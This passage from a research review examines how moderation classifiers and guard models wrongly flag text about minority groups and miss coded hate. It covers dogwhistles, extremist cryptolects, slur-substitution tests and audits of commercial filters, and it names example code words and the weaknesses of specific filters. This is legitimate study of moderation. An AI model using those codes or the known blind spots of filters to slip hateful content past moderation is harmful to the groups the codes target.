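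Perspective and Google return scores without flagging texts, so the researchers divided the median score of each group's harmless texts by the median for all harmless texts. This ratio shows whether a group's harmless texts tend to score higher, but not how many a filter would block. Perspective's worst ratios were 1.58 for LGBT people on conventional text and 1.22 for men on generative-style text. Google's worst ratios were both for non-Christian religions, at 1.20 on conventional text and 3.58 on generative-style text.

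### Over-flagging of majority groups

Men and white people had some of the worst ratios, although sampling bias might be expected to harm only frequently attacked groups. One possible reason is that many conventional texts about race or gender come from political arguments. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 conventional texts that each service had wrongly flagged. Of the 50 flagged by OpenAI, 42 were political and 23 contained biased remarks about a named group.

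Those remarks also cast doubt on some of the "false positives". The original annotators had labelled the texts harmless, but often by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which can miss hate speech that is worded politely. For example, Llama Guard flagged a text claiming that immigration is a plan to eliminate Europeans, and a developer might well want a hate-speech filter to block it. The audit's false positive rates on conventional text therefore probably overstate how often the services make real mistakes.

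Argumentative comments are only part of the explanation. Claude also flagged about a third of the harmless template sentences that named white people, roughly five times its overall rate on the templates. The wording was otherwise the same for every group, so the difference must come from the identity terms.

For generative-style text, the way the researchers assigned films to groups may matter more. They counted a film as being about men if it appeared in lists such as Wikipedia's categories for films about brothers, kings or princes, and as being about women if it passed the Bechdel test, which requires two named women to talk to each other about something other than a man. Films about kings may contain more battles. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that, because the plots differ, they can't attribute the results to the mention of a group alone.

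Non-Christian religions, including Islam and Judaism, were the only category linked to more false positives or higher scores on every service. The analysis accounted for text length, slurs, type of text and the other groups mentioned. Mentioning a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a wrongful flag by about three for OpenAI, four for Claude and five for Llama Guard. The effect on Google's and Perspective's scores was much smaller.

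### Film summaries as a stand-in for generated text

All three services that return verdicts flagged generative-style texts by mistake far less often than conventional ones. But these texts are an imperfect substitute for a language model's output. People wrote the plot summaries for Wikipedia, IMDb and The Movie Database, and Proebsting and colleagues suggest that the summaries may be easier to classify than online comments.

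The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or if the episode had an equivalent television rating, without having annotators read the summaries. They reasoned that if a film is suitable for a 13-year-old, a short description of its plot should be too. That seems sound as a judgement about readers, but it does not establish that a service broke its own rules by flagging the text. A filter for violence may be designed to catch descriptions of killing. Of the wrongly flagged generative-style texts that the researchers read, 32 of 50 for Claude and 29 of 50 for OpenAI involved violence.

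Other flags are harder to justify. Of the 50 flagged texts sampled for Llama Guard, 34 had no violent, sexual, hateful, political or religious content and no bias against a group. One of these described an episode in which a zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a park.

### Different groups, different categories

Most of the services check for several kinds of harm at once, and when they wrongly flag text about a group, the category tends to match a stereotype or common association. Text about disabled people was more likely than other text to be flagged for self-harm. Text about LGBT people was more likely to be flagged as sexual, but so was text about straight people. Text about non-Christian religions was more likely to be flagged as hate.

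Only the last of these errors comes from a hate-speech classifier in the strict sense. If an app's self-harm filter blocks a story about living with depression, adjusting the hate threshold will not help. Developers need to know which category caused a block before they can correct it.

Some of Google's categories identify a text's subject rather than a harm. On generative-style text, its high scores for non-Christian religions came from "Religion & Belief", and its high scores for disability came from "Health". A high score in these categories may be accurate, and it leads to over-blocking only if a developer treats every category as a reason to block.

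### Whether targeted repair works

Proebsting and colleagues see Perspective's results as a sign that the problem can be fixed, since Jigsaw had worked on it for years. On generative-style text, all nine of Perspective's ratios were between 0.88 and 1.22, the narrowest range of any service.

The comparison somewhat favours Perspective. Its ratios use median scores, so they cannot be compared directly with the false positive ratios for Llama Guard and Claude. Google's ratios also use medians, and its worst result on conventional text was better than Perspective's. Most of the conventional texts came from Jigsaw, whose annotators had followed Perspective's labelling guidelines, so the labels suited Perspective better than its competitors. On Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, which Jigsaw had created to expose this problem, Perspective's ratio was still 3.6 for LGBT people and 2.92 for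 disabled people.

OpenAI's service offers a second test, because OpenAI had trained it on similar template sentences. That training largely worked on the templates. The service wrongly flagged no template sentences for six of the nine groups, and although the ratio for LGBT people was 3.59, that represents only about 1% of the harmless sentences. The improvement did not carry over to ordinary comments. The service flagged almost none of the harmless template sentences about non-Christian religions, but 44% of the harmless conventional texts about them. Doubtful labels may explain some of that gap. Even so, training a classifier on simple, harmless sentences that mention Muslims does not seem to teach it to judge heated but legitimate arguments about Islam.

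The evidence that targeted repair works is therefore strongest for short, simple sentences and for the groups that developers chose to include. Borkan and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion, and it is better evidence than the audit because it compares the same product before and after a known change.

Several of the audited systems have since been replaced, and results for newer ones are less detailed. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested ten open models on a balanced set of harmful and harmless texts. Two small general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. However, the Llama model flagged 85% of the harmless texts, so its mistake may have had little to do with the subject. Each of the four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models' average, but Hu did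 not compare results across identity groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that all three guard models it tested flagged sentences that mention transgender people more often than sentences that mention cisgender people.

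## Why coded extremism gets through

A classifier that has learned to associate abuse with slurs and group names often scores coded hate speech that contains neither as low as ordinary conversation. These false negatives come largely from the same learned associations that cause over-blocking.

### Kinds of coding

Much coded hate speech uses dogwhistles, expressions that mean one thing to the general public and something else, often hateful, to an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) lists 340 dogwhistles in English, mostly from the United States. That glossary and later work suggest four kinds of coding, which often overlap.

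One kind of coded language is the in-group term, which means little to outsiders. On incel forums, where men who call themselves "involuntarily celibate" share misogynistic views, users coin words ending in "-cel" for different types of member. An outsider can see that such a word is unusual without knowing what it means.

Other terms also have an innocent meaning. "Cosmopolitan" usually means worldly, but some antisemitic speakers use it to mean Jewish. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) cites "soy", which normally refers to a food but can also imply that someone is liberal and therefore weak and effeminate. The ordinary meaning lets a speaker deny having meant anything else.

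Speakers use allusion to refer to a group by naming a person, institution or event. Some use the name of the financier George Soros, for instance, to mean Jewish people in general.

Finally, a text can imply a stereotype without coded language. One sentence in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin they have in their skin. The sentence is plainly racist, although it contains no slur and names no race.

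All four kinds avoid the words that best separate hateful from harmless text in a classifier's training data. "Cosmopolitan" appears mostly in ordinary writing, so a classifier doesn't learn to raise a text's score for containing it. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested this by replacing group names in hateful messages with dogwhistles. Perspective consistently rated the coded versions far less toxic, although the intended meaning was the same.

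### Why codes drift away from training data

The codes keep changing after a classifier's training data ends. A dogwhistle works only while outsiders miss its second meaning, so it tends to stop working once exposed. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon called it racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that in speeches to Congress, Horton's name quickly passed from very conservative speakers to more liberal ones, and it no longer worked as a dogwhistle.

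Online groups also coin words quickly. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, for *IYKYK*, a study of cryptolects, the private vocabularies of extremist groups. Experts checked 3,050 candidate words from each forum and confirmed 1,401 in-group terms on the incel forum and 399 on Stormfront. Of the incel terms, 570 contained one of seven recurring parts, such as "-cel", so a classifier that detects these parts has some chance of recognising a new compound. Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which offer no such clue.

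Adding every known code to a list of banned words would create new false positives. For example, "Apache" is the name of a transphobic meme, but when de Kock and colleagues sampled ten posts containing the word from one of these forums, all ten were about helicopters. Not everything written in a cryptolect is hateful, either, and one incel post uses three in-group words to recommend exercise.

Retraining on newer posts helps only if annotators recognise the codes. An annotator who doesn't know that "cosmopolitan" can mean Jewish will probably mark an antisemitic post as harmless, and the classifier will learn that mistake. Annotators who misread African American English (AAE) mark harmless posts as hateful.

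### Five commercial services on four datasets

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of implicit and explicit hate. Between March and August 2024, the team sent over five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective.

They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focus on implicit hate. SBIC contains real posts and the stereotypes they imply. The hate in HateXplain, which has short posts, and Civil Comments, which has longer comments, is mainly explicit. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

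| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.5% / 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 20.4% / 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 17.1% / 25.6% |
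| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |

Every service missed a larger share of hateful texts in each implicit dataset than in either explicit one. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen while flagging almost none of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts and missed 20.6% of the hateful ones.

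The pattern for false positives is less consistent. All five services did worst on HateXplain, but Amazon and Perspective flagged few harmless texts in Civil Comments, which is also explicit. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have done well there because it was trained on similar text.

The reported share of hateful ToxiGen sentences that OpenAI's service missed, 33.2%, may be too low. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service was 70.3% accurate on that dataset, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. If the dataset had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, those figures would mean the service missed about 54% of the hateful sentences. For each of the other four services, the reported ToxiGen figures are consistent with one another. OpenAI's service missed fewer hateful sentences than Perspective whichever figure is correct.

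Part of the problem is the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, well above chance, so the scores did contain information about implicit hate, but most of them fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen but also flagged even more of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

Google's service missed fewer hateful ToxiGen sentences than most of its competitors, but it also flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. It evidently flagged these sentences because of their subject, whether or not they were hateful.

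ToxiGen has weaknesses. A language model wrote its sentences through a process designed to produce text that classifiers find difficult. Some of its labels are also doubtful, and Hartmann and colleagues disagreed with or were unsure about its labels more often than HateXplain's. SBIC is a useful check because people wrote its posts. All five services had trouble with it too, though Amazon's and Google's missed only about a quarter of the hateful posts.

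### The words behind the errors

Hartmann and colleagues used a technique called SHAP to find out which words led to the mistakes. It hides different words in a text, records how the score changes, and estimates how much each word contributed to it. Because this takes many queries, they applied it only to texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had misclassified. The results therefore don't show how the services reach correct decisions.

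The words that contributed most to the services wrongly flagging harmless text included "gay", "muslim", "christians" and "jews". Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful ToxiGen text that the services missed, so a sentence that praises a group in order to belittle it can pass because of the praise.

Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones and sorted them by likely cause. Depending on the service, implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target group by something other than its usual name. These shares are approximate because the two coders agreed only moderately well and judged that 7% to 12% of the texts counted as missed were not hateful.

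Counter-speech, or speech that challenges hate, made up 6% to 9% of the wrongly flagged texts. Someone rebutting a hateful claim usually has to repeat part of it, so the rebuttal and the claim share many words. A chatbot correcting a user's prejudice has to do the same, so its correction is likely to be wrongly flagged too.

### An audit of Twitch's chat filter

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reports more extreme results from a test of AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. The researchers set AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs to their strictest level and sent over 107,000 comments to streams that only they could see.

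AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 6% and 7% of those in the two datasets of implicit hate. It caught 19% on SBIC, even though Shukla and colleagues counted only posts with the maximum offensiveness score as hateful.

They then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, confirmed that none contained a slur, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod blocked all 110, so the slur alone made the difference. Blocking the edited messages was correct because they were openly hateful, but the originals had expressed the same contempt.

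To test whether AutoMod flags harmless messages, the researchers chose 20 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless statements containing them, such as educational or empowering ones. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow such words when the speaker's empowering or affectionate intent is clear. Because the test covers only a few phrases, chosen for their sensitivity, it does not measure how often AutoMod blocks ordinary conversation. AutoMod wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of the harmless messages in ToxiGen and the other implicit dataset.

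Some of this behaviour may come from a simple word list. Some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and most of them contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspected that Twitch had a separate, earlier filter. AutoMod also has to work fast enough for live chat, and language models that the researchers prompted with Twitch's guidelines did better. The audit is therefore strong evidence about one product, but it doesn't show that a modern guard model would fail as badly.

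### How one cue produces both errors

Suppose a classifier relies entirely on whether a text contains a slur. Whether its decision is right then depends on whether the slur and the hateful meaning happen to occur together:

| | Hateful meaning | Harmless meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a slur | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly, as with a reclaimed slur |
| Contains no slur | Passed wrongly, as with coded hate | Passed correctly |

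Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors. If a friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur scores 0.8 and a coded attack scores 0.2, any threshold low enough to block the attack will also block the greeting. To separate them, the classifier needs information that leads it to score the attack higher than the greeting.

Real classifiers use more than one cue, but the Twitch audit suggests that profanity matters a great deal. Shukla and colleagues found no profanity in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed. In the dataset with the most false positives, nearly 73% of the wrongly flagged messages contained profanity. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks because two of the four datasets consist mainly of implicit hate, which would contain little profanity anyway. The substitution test is more convincing because the researchers changed only the slur.

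Classifiers can learn exceptions to a cue. Sabadin and colleagues cite results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, on which four classifiers correctly classified harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea" almost every time. On harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, they were right only about 18% to 40% of the time, probably because training data contains many examples of swearing for emphasis and few of slurs used in solidarity.

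Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, argue for measuring over-flagging and missed hate together because they share this cause. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for the two errors comes from different populations. The claim that the same communities suffer both is therefore partly an inference.

### Whether language models recognise the codes

Large language models are trained on far more text than older classifiers, so they might be able to interpret coded terms. In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3 on each dogwhistle with 12 different prompts and found that its performance depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt neither defined dogwhistles nor hinted at a hidden meaning, GPT-3 gave the correct meaning 8.5% of the time. When the prompt included both a definition and the word "secretly", it was right 54.3% of the time. It did better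 on terms from political speech than on internet slang, and it recognised transphobic dogwhistles least often.

An output filter has a harder task than GPT-3 had in that test, because its input doesn't specify which word to examine or indicate that a hidden meaning exists. In their study of cryptolects, de Kock and colleagues therefore tested detection as well as decoding. They measured detection by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the target terms and raises few false alarms. Llama 3.3 did best of the seven models at classifying individual words as in-group terms or not, scoring 0.80 for the incel forum and 0.64 for Stormfront. Results were similar when the models had to pick the terms out of whole posts.

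Examples helped Llama 3.3 explain in-group terms. It explained incel terms correctly 44.7% of the time when given only a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% of the time when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. With ten posts, it explained Stormfront terms correctly 73.5% of the time. Examples were less useful for detection, because most models then found more of the real terms but also labeled more ordinary words as in-group language. A filter that receives one response at a time would not normally have ten examples of an unfamiliar word.

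De Kock and colleagues point out that removing toxic text from training data may leave models less able to recognise extremist language. They did not compare models trained with and without such text, but further training on forum posts improved a smaller classifier. Posts from Stormfront helped it detect hate against immigrants, and posts from the incel forum helped it detect misogyny. They suggest using separate models for writing text and for monitoring it.

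A classifier that knows the coded vocabulary can still misjudge text whose meaning depends on context. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets. Human annotators had labeled 17% of the tweets antisemitic, using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which many governments have adopted but which critics say can restrict criticism of Israel. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66, even with step-by-step instructions and a majority vote over 30 attempts.

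Patel and colleagues then read 260 tweets that all eight models had classified wrongly. Most of the false positives involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes, while most of the misses were quotations or news-style reports. The models flagged tweets in which a typing error had turned "likes" into an antisemitic slur, and a tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles the same slur. Even large models can therefore flag a tweet because of how a word is spelled when its context is harmless. It may be unfair to count some of the misses as errors, however, because the annotators could see images, links and replies that the models could not.

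Results from 2026 are better but still well short of human performance. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well different systems separate implicit hate in English from similar but harmless text. A toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Guard models scored between 0.73 and 0.87, and human annotators reached 0.99. The guard models were not designed for this task, which may have lowered their scores.

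*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that models with ordinary prompts caught between 42% and 59% of implicit hate. A method that combines several AI agents caught 75%, with a false positive rate of about 3%. The remaining errors included stereotypes that readers need wider social and political knowledge to understand. Running several agents on every response would also make a chat product slower and more expensive to run.

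Guard models can disagree about plain cases. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) includes a Stormfront post that calls the presence of Black people on New York's streets the city's biggest problem. Llama Guard and OpenAI's service flagged it, but ShieldGemma passed it. The paper's wider benchmark is less reliable, since it also labels a joke about eating yellow snow as unsafe. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often passed hate expressed through metaphor. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar problem in Bangla, where classifiers often misjudged dehumanising sentences that contained no profanity.

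Most of these studies used models that are now old or small. The strongest models of late 2026 may recognise more codes, but developers often choose smaller models as filters because a filter has to run on every response.

### From people's posts to generated text

People wrote most of the texts in these studies, and people who use dogwhistles are often trying to reach allies without alerting moderators. A chatbot has no allies of its own to reach, so it is probably less likely to invent codes. It can still repeat codes from its training data, or use them because a user asks for a speech or story in an extremist's voice. The classifier is just as likely to miss those codes, because it gives the same words the same score whoever wrote them.

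ToxiGen is more relevant here than the other datasets because a language model wrote its sentences. It shows that generated text can be hateful and still score low, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because its creators set out to produce such sentences. Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots produce coded extremism in normal conversations, or how much of it output filters catch.

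The closest test of filtered output, *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), covers a milder problem, social bias in conversations with six language models. Starting from 240 stereotypes, such as "women are emotional", the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play a user who asks related questions without stating the stereotype or using slurs. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each reply endorsed, justified or normalised the stereotype. For the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, about 12% to 26% of conversations contained at least one biased reply within five turns.

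Hida and colleagues then ran ShieldGemma over the finished conversations. If a question or reply scored 0.5 or more, they counted that turn and all later turns as blocked. ShieldGemma blocked more conversations as they went on, but some of the replies it let through were still biased. In an older benchmark, whose scripted questions are more openly harmful, it blocked most conversations by the fifth turn. ShieldGemma, too, seems to react more readily to openly harmful wording than to a biased reply in a polite conversation.

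These remaining replies are not necessarily false negatives for a hate-speech classifier. Hida and colleagues define bias broadly and note that their definition does not exactly match guard models' policies. A reply that politely agrees that women are emotional is biased, but it is far from extremist propaganda, and many hate-speech policies would allow it. Microsoft's default setting, for instance, is designed to allow stereotypes. The bias labels are also uncertain. When three of the researchers checked 125 replies, their majority label matched GPT-4o-mini's 79% of the time.

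The experiment does show that a reply's biased meaning can depend on the conversation before it. If a user asks whether women are too emotional to lead and the model answers "There is some truth in that", the reply contains no group name, no slur and no stereotype. An output filter that checks only the reply cannot detect what the model has agreed with.

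## Whether guard models that read a written policy do better

A conventional hate-speech classifier has to infer what counts as hate from examples. As OpenAI explains, people label thousands of them according to a policy, and the classifier learns what the examples in each group have in common. A developer can give a guard model the written policy itself, along with a text to classify, and the model returns a label, a category of harm or a probability.

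### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Guard models produce a verdict by predicting the text that follows a prompt. ShieldGemma's prompt contains a policy and the text to check. The model estimates how likely "Yes" and "No" are as answers to whether the text violates the policy, and those estimates are converted into a score between 0 and 1. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out both its reasoning and its conclusion for the developer to read.

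Other guard models learn their criteria mainly in training:

| Guard model | Where its criteria come from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | A policy in the prompt | The probability of a violation |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A policy in the prompt | A conclusion with written reasoning |
| Llama Guard 3 | Training on 14 categories of hazard | Safe or unsafe, and the category |
| Qwen3Guard | Training on its developers' categories | Safe, unsafe or controversial, and the category |
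| WildGuard | Training on 13 categories, with no definition of hate speech | Yes or no to whether a request is harmful, a response is harmful, and a response is a refusal |

If a guard model with its policy in the prompt keeps blocking reclaimed slurs, the developer can add a sentence that allows them. If the model's criteria are fixed, the developer has to adjust the threshold, retrain the model or choose another one. Qwen3Guard gives developers limited control by letting them count "controversial" text as either safe or unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, public test sets apply inconsistent policies, and the stricter setting fits some of them better.

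Developers hoped that a model able to read both a policy and a sentence in context would stop relying on keywords. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for subjects too nuanced for smaller classifiers and for policies that need to change quickly. Some existing policies seem to allow reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for their personal characteristics, and a friendly greeting that uses a reclaimed slur does neither. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear, because it explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group.

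### Reclaimed slurs as a test of context

For *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang tested whether these systems can tell reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. They used 300 social media posts, 100 each containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur beginning with "f", and "b*tch". At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post. In about 59% of the posts, a majority of the annotators considered the slur reclaimed, as an expression of pride or of closeness within the group.

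The researchers tested four moderation systems (omni-moderation, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3) and four related general-purpose models (GPT-4o, WildChat, Gemma 2 and Llama 3). They also ran Perspective for comparison. The general-purpose models labelled each slur reclaimed or derogatory. The three guard models cannot return those labels, so Chance and Chang counted a flagged post as "derogatory" and a passed post as "reclaimed".

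They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If a model labels half of the 300 posts as reclaimed, it would agree with the annotators on about 50% of posts by chance. If it agreed on 65%, its kappa would be (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.30.

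Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for "b*tch" and lowest for the n-word, where the only positive kappa was Llama 3's 0.04. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation were more accurate than that, after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and nearly all the derogatory ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay slur, and nearly always gave "hate" as the category, despite its policy's definition of hate. Omni-moderation made both kinds of error, giving many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment and many derogatory uses of "b*tch" scores close to zero.

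Building a model specifically for moderation brought no consistent advantage. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and the other two pairs were close.

The guard models might do better in practice than they did in this test. WildGuard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's responses, but the test used free-standing posts. The annotators were also asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, and the guard models didn't have that information. The results for omni-moderation are also hard to interpret because *Policy Over Purpose* reports labels and written explanations from it, while the service that OpenAI documents returns scores.

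The annotators often disagreed with one another, too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) built the dataset for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with 21 annotators recruited through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees. It was 0.21 for "b*tch", 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and only 0.06 for the n-word. The systems' results follow the same order, so some of the weakness on language reclaimed in Black communities may come from less certain labels. Uncertain labels would not explain WildGuard's weakness, though, because it flagged the posts on which annotators agreed as readily as the rest.

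### Editing the policy

Chance and Chang tested whether rewriting ShieldGemma's policy would improve its handling of reclaimed language. They ran the model once with its usual hate-speech policy and once with an added statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system tested.

The scores suggest a less encouraging explanation. The added statement lowered the average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a reclaimed post that had scored 0.58 would fall to 0.45 and pass, but so would a derogatory post that fell from 0.54 to 0.48.

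Lowering every score by the same amount has the same effect as raising the threshold. Either change would have improved F1 here even if ShieldGemma could not recognize reclamation, because most of the posts were reclaimed and the model had been flagging too many of them. Chance and Chang therefore conclude that the new wording made ShieldGemma less sensitive overall and no better at telling the two uses apart.

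On average, the scores of reclaimed posts fell about twice as far as those of derogatory posts, which may reflect a slight ability to tell the two apart. But this pattern did not hold for every slur. For the n-word, scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For "b*tch", derogatory uses fell further, by 0.05 compared with 0.02. Comparing AUC before and after the change would be a cleaner test than comparing F1, because an equal fall in every score leaves AUC unchanged.

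Adding definitions to the other systems' prompts raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and omni-moderation and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The explanations changed more consistently, beginning to repeat the definitions' wording whichever label the model chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. Developers may therefore learn more about the prompt than about the post from these explanations.

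A model may also keep to its earlier judgement when the policy changes. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small general-purpose models to remove or allow 500 tweets, first without a policy and then with a permissive one that called for removing only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics. With the permissive policy, Llama-3.1-8B allowed 50.9% of the tweets it had removed without a policy, and Mistral-7B allowed 73.4%.

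The researchers treat the remaining removals as resistance to the policy, which probably overstates the problem. They counted every tweet a model had first removed as a conflict with the new policy, but 150 of the 500 tweets were labelled "hate speech", and the permissive policy would still have required removing some of them. Further training on 1,500 examples labelled under the new policy did not reliably help, since it raised Llama's figure to 60.6% but lowered Mistral's to 64.0%.

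### Guard models and sexual vocabulary

Stranisci and colleagues also studied the question of keywords, by comparing guard models with simple word lists. They took sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran them through four filters that developers use to clean training data. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual words, and the other two are classifiers. They also tested the guard models Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which is based on Mistral-7B.

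All three guard models agreed more with the list of sexual words than with any other filter. The table gives each guard model's kappa with the list and the share of sentences that each system flagged, broken down by the gender mentioned. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts count as flags.

| System | Kappa with sexual-word list | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
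| Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 0.50 | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.50 | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Sexual-word list | – | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |

Qwen3Guard agreed more with the word list (0.50) than with Llama Guard 3 (0.30). This does not prove that Qwen3Guard was matching words, because its policy covers sexual content, and an accurate classifier of sexual content would often agree with a list of sexual words.

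The same uncertainty affects the gap between groups. The word list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.6 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people, and the guard models' ratios were between 1.5 and 1.8. Web pages that mention transgender people may include more pornography, or the guard models may react to sexual words in harmless sentences. Testing pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "transgender" or "cisgender" would separate these explanations, but Stranisci and colleagues compared unrelated sentences.

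The same problem is more extreme in the results for nationality. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central American countries or people, compared with 6.5% for Western Europe. The word list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so nearly all of them contained sexual vocabulary.

The researchers calculated these percentages using only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so Llama Guard 3 would probably flag far fewer than 38.1% of a random sample of sentences about transgender people.

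Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guard models flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Automated systems flagged one sentence in which the writer calls a lesbian and a drag queen the most compelling characters in a story, but the students would have kept it.

The figure of 91.3% probably exaggerates how often the guard models are wrong, and it is not a false positive rate. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be harder than most. The two student annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46. The researchers asked them to weigh the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, rather than judge whether it broke a policy. For example, the annotators favoured keeping an advertisement for escorts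 and a claim that Democrats use asylum as cover for bringing in foreign voters. All three guard models flagged both, and many developers would want a chatbot's output filter to do the same.

### Newer models and longer policies

The systems in both audits are small or old, and stronger models follow a written policy better. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Members of the research team labelled the posts, and the models received Bluesky's label definitions, the reasons behind its rules, and detailed instructions with exceptions.

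The team judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts to be unsafe. Gemini 3.5 caught about two thirds of these, and just over half of the posts it flagged were unsafe, for an F1 of 0.60. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, and Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 because it flagged almost nothing. With so few unsafe posts, a few different decisions could change these scores noticeably.

When the models had only short definitions of each label, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. A developer whose filter blocks too much may therefore benefit from spelling out what is allowed, at least with a capable model.

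The specialised guard models did much worse. Llama Guard 4, using its own categories, flagged 15.3% of 1,000 harmless posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, it flagged 4.5%, so it still responds at least partly to a new policy despite its training. But Llama 4, the general-purpose model it is based on, flagged only 2.0% with the same policy. On the random posts, Llama 4 had an F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.24 for Llama Guard 4.

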